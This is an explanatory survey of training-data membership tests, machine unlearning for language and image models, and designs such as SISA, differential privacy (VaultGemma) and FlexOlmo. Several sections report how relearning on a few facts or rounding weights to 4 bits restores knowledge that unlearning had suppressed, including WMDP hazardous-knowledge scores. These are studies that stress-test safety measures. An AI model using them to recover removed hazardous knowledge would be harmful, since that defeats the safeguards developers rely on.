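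so accepting the ten lowest out of 1,000 gives at most 1%. Nobody needs to retrain the model or know what else was in its training data. It doesn't matter if the model is odd, because the randomness comes from the draw.

The proof requires that the owner draw the string uniformly at random and that the draw can affect the model only through training on the string. The string should therefore be meaningless and hidden. If people started quoting it, the model might learn it from the quotations, as with Harry Potter. The method can't help with a book already in circulation.

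A test with a low false-positive rate can still miss strings the model trained on. In the Smart Compose experiment described earlier, a canary planted 10,000 times only just reached the top thousandth of possible strings. A string on a single web page will usually rank in the middle even if the model trained on it, so a middling rank doesn't show that the string was left out of the training data.

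Watermarking spreads the random signal through the text. The owner uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and rewrites the text to favour green ones. A model trained on enough of this text will tend to favour them too. Zhang and colleagues give an example of a passage with 28 green tokens, where about 9 would be expected without a watermark. The probability of getting that many by chance is 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. They report that detection can work with high confidence even if only 5% of the training text carries the watermark.

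Their last exception is extraction, which needs no preparation by the owner. They estimate its false-positive rate as roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of equally plausible continuations. If someone tries 100 prompts and there are a trillion equally plausible continuations, the chance of a coincidence is about 1 in 10 billion. Nobody can count the continuations exactly, but a long and unusual passage has so many that the exact number hardly matters.

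### Undetectable is not the same as without influence

A record may have influenced the model even if a given test can't distinguish it from a non-member. In the OLMo experiment, the loss test performed close to chance, yet comparing the model with the official one showed that the documents had changed it. After the further training that turns such a model into a chatbot, 89% of the average effect remained.

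The influence of the planted documents faded over time but did not disappear. Documents planted in roughly the first sixth of the training stage had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end. Their remaining effect was still about as large as that of documents planted late, because the model was learning faster when it saw the early ones.

For privacy, it can be enough that nobody can detect whether a record was used. If the danger is that an employer or insurer could learn that someone's medical letter was in a dataset of patients, it doesn't matter that the letter slightly changed a few weights, as long as nobody can tell that it was used. But a claim that use is undetectable has to cover the best test the employer or insurer could realistically run, including one with comparison models, and it has to hold for unusual letters as well as average ones. The claim may also stop being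 true as tests improve. Carlini and colleagues warn that training methods that resisted older tests may fail against stronger ones. Differential privacy limits in advance how well any test can do.

Making a record's use undetectable is not enough for someone who objects to the use itself, such as an author who wants a developer to give up what the model gained from a book. It also doesn't protect a group of records. A test that can't detect whether any single letter was used might still show that a model trained on one hospital's letters, if it compares many of them with suitable controls.

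Developers also use membership tests to check whether they have erased a record. As with extraction, a negative result is weak evidence of erasure if the test would have been negative before the erasure too, which is likely for most records that a large language model was trained on only once.

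## Attempts to erase data from a model already trained

Retraining a large language model without the unwanted data is usually too expensive, unless the developer designed the system so that only a small part needs retraining. Most research on erasing data from language models therefore studies approximate unlearning, which is usually a short round of extra training meant to bring the model close to what retraining without the data would have produced.

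### How the methods work

Most methods minimise a sum of two terms, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give as

forget term + α × retain term

The forget term is large when the model still performs well on the forget set. The retain term is usually the ordinary loss on data whose effects the developer wants to keep, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The methods differ mainly in the forget term.

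Gradient ascent reverses training by changing the weights at each step to raise the loss on the forget set. This loss has no upper limit, so the method keeps raising it long after the text has become improbable, and damages the rest of what the model has learned. When Zhang and colleagues used gradient ascent without a retain term, the model's scores on the forget set fell to zero, but so did its score on the material it was supposed to keep. Developers therefore combine gradient ascent with a retain term.

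Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adapts a technique that trains chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers. It treats the forget set as worse answers and does without the better ones. The loss that Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, give for it can be rewritten for a single text as

(2/β) × log(1 + *r*^β)

where *r* is the probability the model now gives the text, divided by the probability the original model gave it, and β is a setting. At the start *r* is 1. As *r* falls towards zero, the loss flattens out and the pressure on the text's log-probability fades. With β = 1, a text that has become 100 times less probable is under about 2% of the initial pressure. Gradient ascent would still be pushing as hard as at the start.

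Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works inside the network. At each layer, a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, which researchers call its internal representation. For text in the forget set, RMU trains the model to move these lists towards a random target by minimising

‖*h* − *c* × *u*‖²

where *h* is the list for one token, *u* is a fixed random direction and *c* sets how far along it the target lies. For other text, RMU keeps the lists close to what they were. The later layers then receive something close to noise when the forgotten subject comes up.

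These objectives make certain text improbable or scramble the model's processing of it, but none of them trains the model towards the state that retraining would have produced. An early method for removing knowledge of the Harry Potter books, however, tried to estimate what a model that had never read them would write, and trained the model on that estimate. Deeb and Roger (2024) report in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that testers could still extract the information, in some cases just by changing the format of the questions.

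### What the benchmarks measure

TOFU, one of three benchmarks that appear in much of this research, consists of invented biographies. Researchers train an existing model on all of them, try to remove some, and compare the result with a model trained only on the rest. Because the people don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else.

MUSE uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Zhang and colleagues used four of its measures: how closely the model's continuations of passages from the forget set match the original text, how well it answers questions about that set, how well it answers questions about the retain set, and whether a membership test gives the same result on it as on the retrained reference model.

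A model that has unlearned the novels should score about the same as the reference model, which was trained without them, rather than zero. On a scale from 0 to 100, the reference model scored 14.3 for continuing passages from the novels, because some overlap in wording is unavoidable, while the original model scored 99.8. On questions about the novels, the reference model scored 28.9 and the original 59.4. Some unlearned models scored 0.0 for continuing passages, so they differ from a model that was never trained on the novels.

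The measures can also disagree. Gradient ascent with one kind of retain term stopped the model from producing the news articles, but a membership test could still pick them out about as well as before. The continuation score fell to 14.1, below the reference model's 20.8. On the membership measure, where 0 means a match with the reference model, the unlearned model scored −91.6, close to the original's −99.8.

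WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. It measures whether a model knows about a subject, regardless of which documents it learned from. Researchers usually have no model trained without the hazardous documents to compare against, and treat 25%, the expected score from guessing among four options, as the floor. Such a model might score higher by using general scientific knowledge. Deeb and Roger also found that some WMDP questions test skills or rely on the same facts as other questions, so they used a filtered version.

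Another weakness of TOFU and MUSE is that they mostly test the removal of data that researchers added in a late, short round of training, while real requests usually concern data from the main training run.

### Removing planted text from Hubble

The Hubble models avoid that weakness because Wei and colleagues planted the test items in the main training run. Their unlearning experiment used the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The test items were passages from obscure books and invented biographies, each of which had appeared 256 times in training. The model had certainly memorised these, so there was something to remove. They tried to make it forget half of the items, the forget set, while keeping the other half, which were the same kind of text.

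The goal was for the unlearned model to do no better on the forget set than the matching model that never saw any planted text, while doing as well on everything else as it did before unlearning.

Wei and colleagues tried RMU, representation rerouting and SatImp, searching over many settings for each. Representation rerouting turns internal representations away from their original direction, and SatImp gives the tokens in the forget set different weights. None of the methods reached the target, though SatImp came closest. All three lowered performance on the forget set towards that of the matching model, but they also damaged performance on the half that the model should have kept and on planted-style text that it had never seen. Using the half to be kept as the retain set should have protected it, but the overall pattern stayed the same, and RMU and representation rerouting did worse.

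The methods therefore seem to worsen the model's performance on a whole kind of text. Using one of them to remove one person's biography would probably make the model worse on other people's biographies too.

### Training on some forgotten facts and testing on others

The speed of relearning means little without a comparison model that never saw the material. Deeb and Roger point out another problem with relearning tests, which is that retraining a model on the forgotten facts teaches it those facts again.

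They start from a definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the correct answer had been 1949 and the model had learned that instead, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. In symbols,

I(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *Y* is the answer, *U*(θ) is the unlearned weights, and I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one reveals about the other.

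Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger approximated it with an experiment on Llama 3 8B. They unlearned a set of facts, trained the model again on about four-fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. The date of one event doesn't reveal the date of another. If the model gets the held-back dates right, the answers must have been in its weights already, and the new training only made the model willing to give them. The measure is

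recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after this training / accuracy of the original model after the same training

They tested RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. For facts from the main training run, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method, at settings where the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on other questions. These facts included dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions and the filtered WMDP questions. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. With RMU on the dates, accuracy after retraining stayed high even at settings that reduced the model's accuracy to 25% on questions it should still have been able to answer.

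Correct guesses count towards the recovery rate. If the original model gets 70% of questions right, a model that guesses among four options has a recovery rate of 36% (25% divided by 70%). A rate of 88% is still far above that.

Deeb and Roger have a reference model for only one of their datasets, a list of invented people with random birth years. When a model that had never seen the list was trained on four-fifths of it, it got at most 31.2% of the remaining fifth right. Unlearning by gradient ascent or by training on wrong answers gave recovery rates below 35% on this dataset, so those models behaved much like one that had never learned the birth years. RMU's recovery rate was still high. Deeb and Roger suspect that late training makes shallow changes that are easy to undo, in which case benchmarks such as TOFU overstate how well unlearning works.

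For the facts from the main training run, there is no comparison model that was trained without them. General ability might explain some of the recovery on exam questions, which a model can answer by reasoning, but it is a poor explanation for the recovery of dates.

Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could detect information they knew was there. They taught a model the birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them using only the second half, so the first half still held all of them. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays was 35% after unlearning and 83% after the relearning test. But a low result wouldn't prove removal, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts might not bring back the others.

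### Rounding the weights

People who run models on ordinary computers often store each weight in fewer bits to save memory. This is called quantisation. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, so the software rounds it to the nearest one:

rounded weight = Δ × round(weight / Δ), with Δ = largest weight / 2^(*N* − 1)

where *N* is the number of bits. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the largest weight is 200, so the step Δ is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 5 to 8, both values round to 0 at 4 bits, and the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to about 4.7 and 7.8, and the change survives.

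Rounding a model's weights can undo unlearning because unlearning changes them only slightly. The common benchmarks use learning rates of 0.00001 or less to protect the rest of the model, while the main training run of Llama 3 8B used up to 0.0003. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation: if enough weights round to the same values as before unlearning, the rounded unlearned model becomes indistinguishable from the rounded original.

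Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on MUSE. These are the scores for continuing passages from the Harry Potter novels:

| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, keeping predictions close to the original's on the retain set | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO, same retain term | 12.4 | 70.9 |
| NPO, ordinary retain loss | 0.4 | 66.0 |
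| Gradient ascent, ordinary retain loss | 0.0 | 17.9 |

The simplest rounding method uses no text, so it can't have taught the models anything about Harry Potter, and the passages must already have been in the weights. The reference model's score hardly changed, so rounding doesn't in itself make a model better at continuing these novels. This test has the clearest comparison of the language model stress tests in this section.

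For the model in the last row of the table, the score on questions about the novels also rose, from 2.9 at full precision to 33.7 at 4 bits, although the row looks like an exception. The reference model scored 24.1 at 4 bits. Across the methods with a retain term, models at full precision kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and models rounded to 4 bits kept 83%. Rounding to 8 bits changed little.

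The obvious remedy is to change the weights more. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and confined the changes to the parts of the network most involved with the forget set. This held the 4-bit score to 16.4 for the method in the third row. With another method, however, the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2. *KUDA* (2026), a newer method that alters internal representations, also preserved forgetting at 8 and 4 bits, though the models lost some general ability at 4 bits.

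### Comparing internal representations

A model could give the same answers as the reference model and still process the forgotten data differently. Yong, Ong and Chan tested this in *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) on image classifiers, after various methods had been used to remove one category of picture. They trained ten reference models from scratch without that category, rather than one, because retrained models also differ from each other.

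The comparison used a similarity score that is close to 1 when two networks represent the same pictures in a similar way internally. On pictures of the forgotten category, the retrained models scored between 0.78 and 0.84 when compared with each other, and another retrained model, held back as a check, averaged 0.80. The seven unlearning methods all scored lower, with a maximum of 0.63, even though six of them produced models that recognised practically none of the forgotten pictures, just like the retrained ones.

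The unlearned models differ from what retraining would have produced, but that doesn't by itself show that they still hold the category. A network can be very unlike a retrained one because it kept too much or because unlearning damaged it. The original model, which certainly held the category, scored 0.58, while a method called Amnesiac scored 0.09.

Yong and colleagues therefore added a relearning test, in which they trained the models on five pictures from the forgotten category until they recognised 90% of new ones:

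| Model | Successful runs | Passes through the data | Accuracy on other categories afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | – | – |

Most of the retrained models learned the category from five pictures, although they had never seen it before. Compared with those models, the 30 passes for SSD, which weakens the weights that matter most for the forget set, are suspicious. A tester who had only the SSD model could not have known this. The result for POUR-D, which edits representations directly, is also suspicious next to the retrained models. SCRUB's quick recovery means much less, because the model got everything else wrong and may have put every picture in the forgotten category.

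Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, tested whether unlearned classifiers could relearn a forgotten category without real pictures. They generated random points in the space of internal representations, assigned the forgotten label to those the classifier was least sure about, and retrained only the last layer. Several classifiers then recognised real pictures of the forgotten category again. Because a classifier with good general-purpose features can do this even if it never saw the category, they subtracted the score of a matched model retrained without it. Only some of the unlearning methods produced classifiers that scored higher than the retrained model, so for the others, recovery was not evidence that any information about the category had survived.

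### Slightly altered inputs

Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, looked at what happens near the forgotten pictures. They add a little noise to a picture, too little for a person to notice, and compute

residual knowledge = Pr[unlearned model recognises the altered picture] / Pr[retrained model recognises it]

If the unlearned model recognises 60 of 100 altered copies and the retrained model 50, the ratio is 1.2. A ratio above 1 suggests that unlearning worked on the exact picture but left some of what the model had learned about altered copies of it.

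In these experiments, the developer removed half the pictures in one category. The retrained model learned the category from the other half and recognised about 90% of the removed pictures without having seen them. An unlearned model should therefore also recognise about 90%, so a simple accuracy test can't reveal much. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, more than 7% of the forgotten pictures showed residual knowledge at a small level of noise. Methods that trained only on the remaining pictures had ratios about as high as the original model's.

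Hsu and colleagues also prove that some disagreement near the forgotten pictures is unavoidable even when unlearning meets the (ε, δ) standard described earlier. But with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the probability of disagreement that the theorem guarantees is at most about 0.02%, so the experiments are better evidence. However, a ratio above 1 in the experiments could also occur because the unlearned model is more robust to noise in general. Comparing the ratio on forgotten pictures with the ratio on pictures neither model had seen would help to distinguish the two explanations.

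The proposed remedy, RURK, trains the model to stop recognising altered copies of the forgotten pictures. It mostly kept the ratio near or below 1. It also slowed relearning. The model needed more than 30 passes to relearn the forgotten pictures, compared with about 17 for the retrained model and one for gradient ascent with a retain term. RURK therefore passes the stress test, but its slower relearning means that it still doesn't match the retrained model, which is the reference.

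### Methods that hold up better

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why relearning works so well on language models. Internal representations vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along many others. Unlearning mostly changes the few dominant directions, and relearning often reverses more than 90% of that change. In their simplified analysis, the share of the change that relearning reverses along a given direction is about

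1 − e^(−*c* × σ² × *T*)

where σ² is the variance along that direction, *T* is the number of relearning steps and *c* is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance needs a hundred times as many steps.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), leaves the dominant directions out of the forget term, so unlearning has to act through the others. They tested it with Deeb and Roger's procedure on the cybersecurity questions from WMDP, where the original Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.6%. One existing method lowered the score to 27.3%, but the relearning test brought it back up to 55.8%. MCU combined with CIR, an older technique that removes dominant directions from each weight update, lowered the score to 25.9%, and relearning raised it only to 31.6%. The model's score on a general exam hardly changed, from 65.1% to 64.7%.

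Most of this improvement came from CIR. The score after relearning was 37.2% with CIR alone, compared with 52.0% with MCU alone. The combination is still a large advance on the methods that Deeb and Roger tested, and its score of 31.6% is not far above guessing.

It is less clear whether the knowledge has gone. The formula describes how long relearning takes, but information can still be in a model even if the change that suppressed it is slow to reverse. Xiao and colleagues argue that extra steps alone would not reliably restore the minor directions. But Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, a method designed to make a model hard to retrain on harmful material, and after a wider search over training settings they got accuracy as good as from training the original model. A method that resists one relearning test may fail another, so its results apply mainly to the range of tests its developers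 tried.

For some purposes, it may not matter that the information remains in the model. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that removing information is more than safety strictly requires, and that making it sufficiently hard to reach could be enough. But they worry that nobody can measure this difficulty well, because a prompt the testers didn't think of may still extract the information. Whether incomplete removal matters also depends on who has the weights. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can stop users from retraining it or rounding its weights. Once the weights are public, anyone can do both, and Xiao and colleagues note that even training on unrelated tasks can undo unlearning by accident.

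### Removing data and preventing outputs

Many disagreements about whether unlearning works come from treating two goals as one. Bogen and colleagues distinguish between removing the influence of particular training data and preventing a model from producing certain outputs, and argue that achieving one doesn't ensure the other.

Even removing data completely may not stop a model from producing similar output. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contains no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, yet it can draw a recognisable one because the data includes people's own photographs from places such as Disney World. Retraining a model without Disney's own pictures would remove them completely, but Disney would still have much the same complaint.

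A model can also reveal personal information that was erased from its training data. Suppose a developer retrains a medical model without one patient's records, but keeps those of many similar patients. A user who supplies the patient's age, address and other details may still get a correct guess about that person's health, because the model can infer it from the prompt and the other patients' records. Erasing the patient's own data cannot prevent this, so the problem would remain even with a perfect unlearning method.

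Which goal matters depends on the complaint. Someone who never agreed to the use of their data wants it removed, and blocking outputs doesn't address that. Bogen and colleagues add that such a person may not object to what the model infers from data that others agreed to share. Someone who fears exposure mainly needs the outputs to stop. The EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar remedy in 2019, when it required Google to hide certain search results in the relevant countries without necessarily deleting the underlying data.

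Hazardous knowledge does not fit either goal well. It is spread over many documents, so there is no definite set of data to remove, and someone may use a harmless-looking output in a dangerous way. Bogen and colleagues believe that no unlearning method can control such later uses.

The right test depends on whether the promise is that a model won't produce certain outputs or that the data has been removed. The best test of a promise about outputs is a determined attempt to extract them from the system as people will use it, including with its weights quantized to 4 bits if they will run it that way. Testing a promise of removal requires a comparison with a model retrained without the data. A later section discusses whether an outsider could ever confirm removal from the weights.

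### What an erasure can reveal

Unlearning creates a second model, and people who have both can compare them. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which such comparisons showed which records a developer had removed, or made it possible to partly reconstruct them. Someone who asks for a record to be erased may therefore draw attention to it.

Xue and colleagues removed some pictures from the training data of image classifiers and measured how the models' confidence changed on other pictures. Confidence stayed fairly stable on pictures that were still in the training data, which the models had memorised, and shifted more on pictures that had never been in it. A user who requests a deletion and can query the model before and after can use this difference to infer whose data remains.

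Better unlearning doesn't remove the risk, because the risk comes from the difference between the models before and after erasure, and even exact retraining produces a difference. In the example of the four salaries, the employer erases the salary of 80 perfectly by replacing the published average of 50 with 40. Neither average reveals the salary alone, but anyone who kept the old one and knows that the list went from four people to three can calculate 4 × 50 − 3 × 40 = 80.

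## Systems designed so that data can be removed or never learned

Removing data from a finished model is hard because each training step builds on the ones before it. Developers who expect deletion requests can prepare before training by confining each record to one part of the system or by limiting how much any record can change the weights. They can also leave some material out of the training data.

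### Retraining one part of the system

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training in *Machine Unlearning*. The developer divides the training data at random into groups, or shards, and trains a separate model on each. These models never exchange information. Each model votes on the label for a new picture, and the label with the most votes wins.

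When someone asks for a record to be deleted, the developer removes it from its shard and retrains that shard's model from scratch. The other models never trained on the record, so they don't need retraining. This is exact unlearning, because the result follows the same distribution as a SISA system trained without the record.

With *S* equal shards, one deletion costs about 1/*S* of a full retraining. A batch of deletions costs more because the records are usually in different shards. The chance that a particular shard escapes one random deletion is 1 − 1/*S*, so the chance that it escapes *k* of them is about (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*. The expected number of shards to retrain is therefore

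*S* × (1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*)

With 20 shards, this gives:

| Deletions in the batch | Shards to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 12.8 |
| 60 | 19.1 |

Handling 20 deletions together thus saves only about a third of the computation needed to retrain everything. Handling them one at a time would save nothing, since retraining on a twentieth of the data 20 times takes as much computation as one full retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues found that the savings disappear once there are about three times as many requests as shards, which fits the last row. A single person's request can also affect about 13 shards if it covers 20 photographs spread at random over them.

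A developer who can predict which people will ask for deletion can group their data in a few small shards, so most requests affect only those shards. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that this could make the system's predictions less fair, because the people the system already treats badly may be the most likely to withdraw their data.

Slicing further reduces retraining. The developer trains a shard's model on the first slice of its data, saves a copy of the weights, continues training on the first two slices, saves another copy, and so on. If a deleted record was in slice 30, the developer goes back to the copy saved before slice 30, discards the later copies, and retrains from there. On average this saves at most a third of the retraining, because the later stages use the most data. Slicing takes extra storage but doesn't reduce accuracy if the developer adjusts the length of training.

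Sharding does reduce accuracy. Bourtoule and colleagues tested systems with 20 shards of 50 slices each:

| Task | Deletions | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 points |
| Photographed house numbers | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 points |
| ImageNet photographs | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

For ImageNet, a prediction counts as correct if the right label is among the system's top five. The dataset has 1,000 categories with about 1,300 pictures each, so each of the 20 models trains on only about 64 pictures per category. Voting also makes rare cases harder to recognize. If the training data contains a single picture of a hummingbird hawk-moth, only one model trains on it, and the other 19 can outvote that model.

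Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy by starting every shard's model from a network already trained on a large public dataset. The loss fell to less than one point by the same top-five measure when they used ten shards on another set of pictures. But the guarantee then covers only the data in the shards, because removing a picture from the public dataset would require retraining the starting network and every model built on it.

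The averaging also helps protect privacy. As the example of the published salaries showed, people can learn about a deleted record by comparing a system before and after the deletion. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) tested this kind of attack on a SISA system with five shards, and suggests that averaging makes the attack harder by reducing the influence of any one record.

### Why SISA is hard to use for large language models

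Voting works when the models choose from a fixed list of labels. For other tasks, *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) combined the models differently, such as by adding up their answers when the task was to count records. For text, a developer could average the probabilities that the models give to each possible next token. All 20 models would then have to run for every token, and each would have learned from only a twentieth of the data.

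The developer could train a single model to imitate the 20 models, which would take less computation to run. But that model would have learned indirectly from every shard, so any deletion would require retraining it. The same is true of anything else the developer trains on the combined output. Bourtoule and colleagues avoided even a small extra model for weighting the votes, partly because it might need retraining after a deletion.

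The formula above doesn't account for duplicates in web text. A poem that appears on a thousand websites will be in all 20 shards, so removing it means retraining everything. Language models are also most likely to memorise texts with many copies, so SISA saves the least retraining for the texts whose removal matters most.

Work on SISA continues, but mostly on smaller systems. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), for example, uses it to remove whole categories from convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition. Bogen and colleagues avoid the name "exact unlearning" for such methods because people could take it to mean that a model can unlearn anything exactly. The methods remove records that someone has identified in the training data, but they can't target a general idea that the model has learned from many records.

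### Certified removal

Some methods change a trained model without retraining any part of it and still come with a proof that the result meets the (ε, δ) standard for approximate unlearning described earlier. Researchers call this certified removal. Let *A* be the training procedure, *D* the training data, *x* the record to remove and *U* the removal procedure. The proof must show that, for every set *T* of possible models,

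Pr[*U*(*A*(*D*), *D*, *x*) is in *T*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D* without *x*) is in *T*] + δ

and the same with the two probabilities swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, the removal is exact.

An average shows how this can work. The average of a list of salaries is the number with the smallest total squared distance from them. A graph of that total for every possible number is a bowl-shaped curve with the average at the bottom. Removing a salary moves the bottom, and the slope and curvature of the new curve at the old average are enough to calculate where it went. In the earlier example, removing the 80 leaves a slope of 60 and a curvature of 6 at the old average of 50, so the new average is 50 − 60/6 = 40.

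Logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, also has a bowl-shaped loss, but the curvature varies from place to place, so the same calculation lands slightly off the new bottom. If the developer can prove that this error is small, they can hide it by adding a larger amount of random noise. The resulting model could then just as well have come from retraining with a different draw of the noise. More noise gives a smaller ε but a less accurate model.

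A neural network's loss can have many minima instead of one, and nobody has a useful bound on the error of such a calculation. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny notes in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) that the first certified removal method applied only to linear and logistic regression. According to Bourtoule and colleagues, its developers extended it to more complex models by keeping most of the network fixed and removing data only from a simple final part. The fixed part had to be trained either on public data, which the certificate doesn't cover, or with differential privacy.

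### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the effect of every record during training, before anyone has asked for a deletion. A training procedure *A* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one record, and every set *T* of possible models,

Pr[*A*(*D*) is in *T*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*A*(*D*′) is in *T*] + δ

Either dataset may be the one with the extra record. The formula resembles the one for certified removal but includes no removal procedure. The model as first trained is already close, in this sense, to one trained without any given record. A developer could therefore leave the model unchanged after a single deletion request and still meet the definition of certified removal with the same ε and δ.

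Bourtoule and colleagues don't accept this as unlearning. They require a deleted record to have no influence on the model. That would take ε = 0, and a model trained that way could learn nothing from its data. Leaving the model unchanged also stops working as deletion requests accumulate. For a group of *k* records, the guarantee holds only with *k* × ε in place of ε (and a larger δ). Twenty requests at ε = 2 give an effective ε of 40, and e^40 is too large for the formula to set a useful limit.

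The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy changes the gradient step. The software computes a separate gradient for each example and shortens any that exceeds a fixed limit. It then sums the gradients, adds random noise, and updates the weights. No single example can move the sum by more than the limit, which is about as large as the noise. A pattern shared by thousands of examples can move the sum thousands of times as far, so the model can still learn it.

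### What the guarantee means for membership tests

Let *T* be the set of models for which a membership test flags a certain record, let *D* be the data with the record and *D*′ the data without it. The left side of the definition is then the probability of a correct flag, and the probability on the right is that of a false one. This gives

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. If δ is negligible, a test with a 1% false-positive rate can identify at most 7.4% of members, and a test with a 0.1% rate can identify at most 0.74%. The limit weakens quickly as ε grows. At a 1% false-positive rate, the maximum is 55% with ε = 4, and with ε = 5 the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit.

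The same ratio limits what a tester can conclude about one person. If the tester starts with even odds (50%) that the person's record was used, a positive result when ε = 2 can raise the odds to at most 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%.

The privacy guarantee's limit of 7.4% applies to every record, however unusual, and to every possible test, even if the tester knows all the other records and has unlimited computing power. In the OLMo experiment, where the model had no privacy guarantee, even the best-informed test caught fewer than 9% of the documents planted once, at a 1% false-positive rate. That figure is close to 7.4%, but it is an average for one particular test, and some documents were much easier to detect.

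### VaultGemma

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained with differential privacy from the beginning. According to the paper, it was the largest open-weight language model trained this way as of October 2025. Google used the same mixture of 13 trillion tokens as for its earlier Gemma 2 models.

Developers more often apply differential privacy only to fine-tuning. Sinha and colleagues warn that this can give a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorised personal information during the main training run, and private fine-tuning doesn't erase it.

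VaultGemma's guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the limits worked out above apply to it. Each training step summed the gradients of about 518,000 sequences and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.61 times the maximum length of one sequence's gradient. A single sequence could therefore move the sum by at most about 1.6 times the noise's standard deviation, while a pattern common to 10,000 sequences could move it by up to 16,000 times that standard deviation.

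The guarantee protects sequences of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, not individual people or documents. The software packed short documents together and split long ones. A 100,000-word novel fills about 130 sequences, so ε for the whole novel would be about 260, too high for the formal guarantee to give any real protection. Someone who has written thousands of forum posts also gets no real protection from it.

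Repetition weakens the guarantee in the same way. A document could appear up to seven times in the training mixture, though fewer than three times for most sources, and each copy counts as a separate unit. A short document that appears twice therefore has an effective ε of 4. These are worst-case limits, and the actual leak may be much smaller, but it could also exceed what the advertised ε of 2 would allow.

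Sinha and colleagues also ran the standard 50-token extraction test on about a million training passages, counting both exact matches and continuations that differed from the original by up to 10%. They found no memorised passages in VaultGemma, but found some in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy. This result is more informative than a failed extraction alone because the test can detect memorisation in similar models. However, VaultGemma is also weaker than its non-private counterpart and might complete fewer passages for that reason.

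The cost in capability was large:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Easy school science | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Completing everyday scenes | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |

Sinha and colleagues rate VaultGemma as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier, such as GPT-2. Privacy explains only part of the gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2. Performance on trivia suffered most, which is unsurprising because the answer to a trivia question may appear in only a few documents, and the noise that hides one person's record also hides rare facts.

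*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found a smaller difference in the accuracy of longer texts. When the models wrote about science, the average factual score was 39.5% for VaultGemma, 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2.

### Parts that can be switched off

*FlexOlmo* (2025) describes language models made of separately trained parts, called experts. One expert trains on public data, and each organisation with private data trains its own expert without sharing the data. A routing mechanism then combines the experts and decides which of them to use. If an organisation withdraws its data, the operator leaves out that organisation's expert without retraining anything.

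The largest versions of FlexOlmo had 37 billion parameters, of which 20 billion were active at a time. Across 31 tasks, combining the public expert with those of other data owners improved results by an average of 41% over the public expert alone, as if a score of 50 rose to about 70. FlexOlmo was much larger in scale than the SISA experiments, and it gained from the private data, whereas SISA's shards had reduced accuracy. Part of the reason is that FlexOlmo does not divide its data as finely as SISA. Its public expert trains on all the public text at once, so removing a public document would mean retraining that expert.

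The private experts have the same limitation on a smaller scale. A publisher can withdraw its whole archive immediately, but if one author asks it to remove an article, it has to retrain its expert. Leaving out the expert also doesn't remove the article's influence if the article was in the public data.

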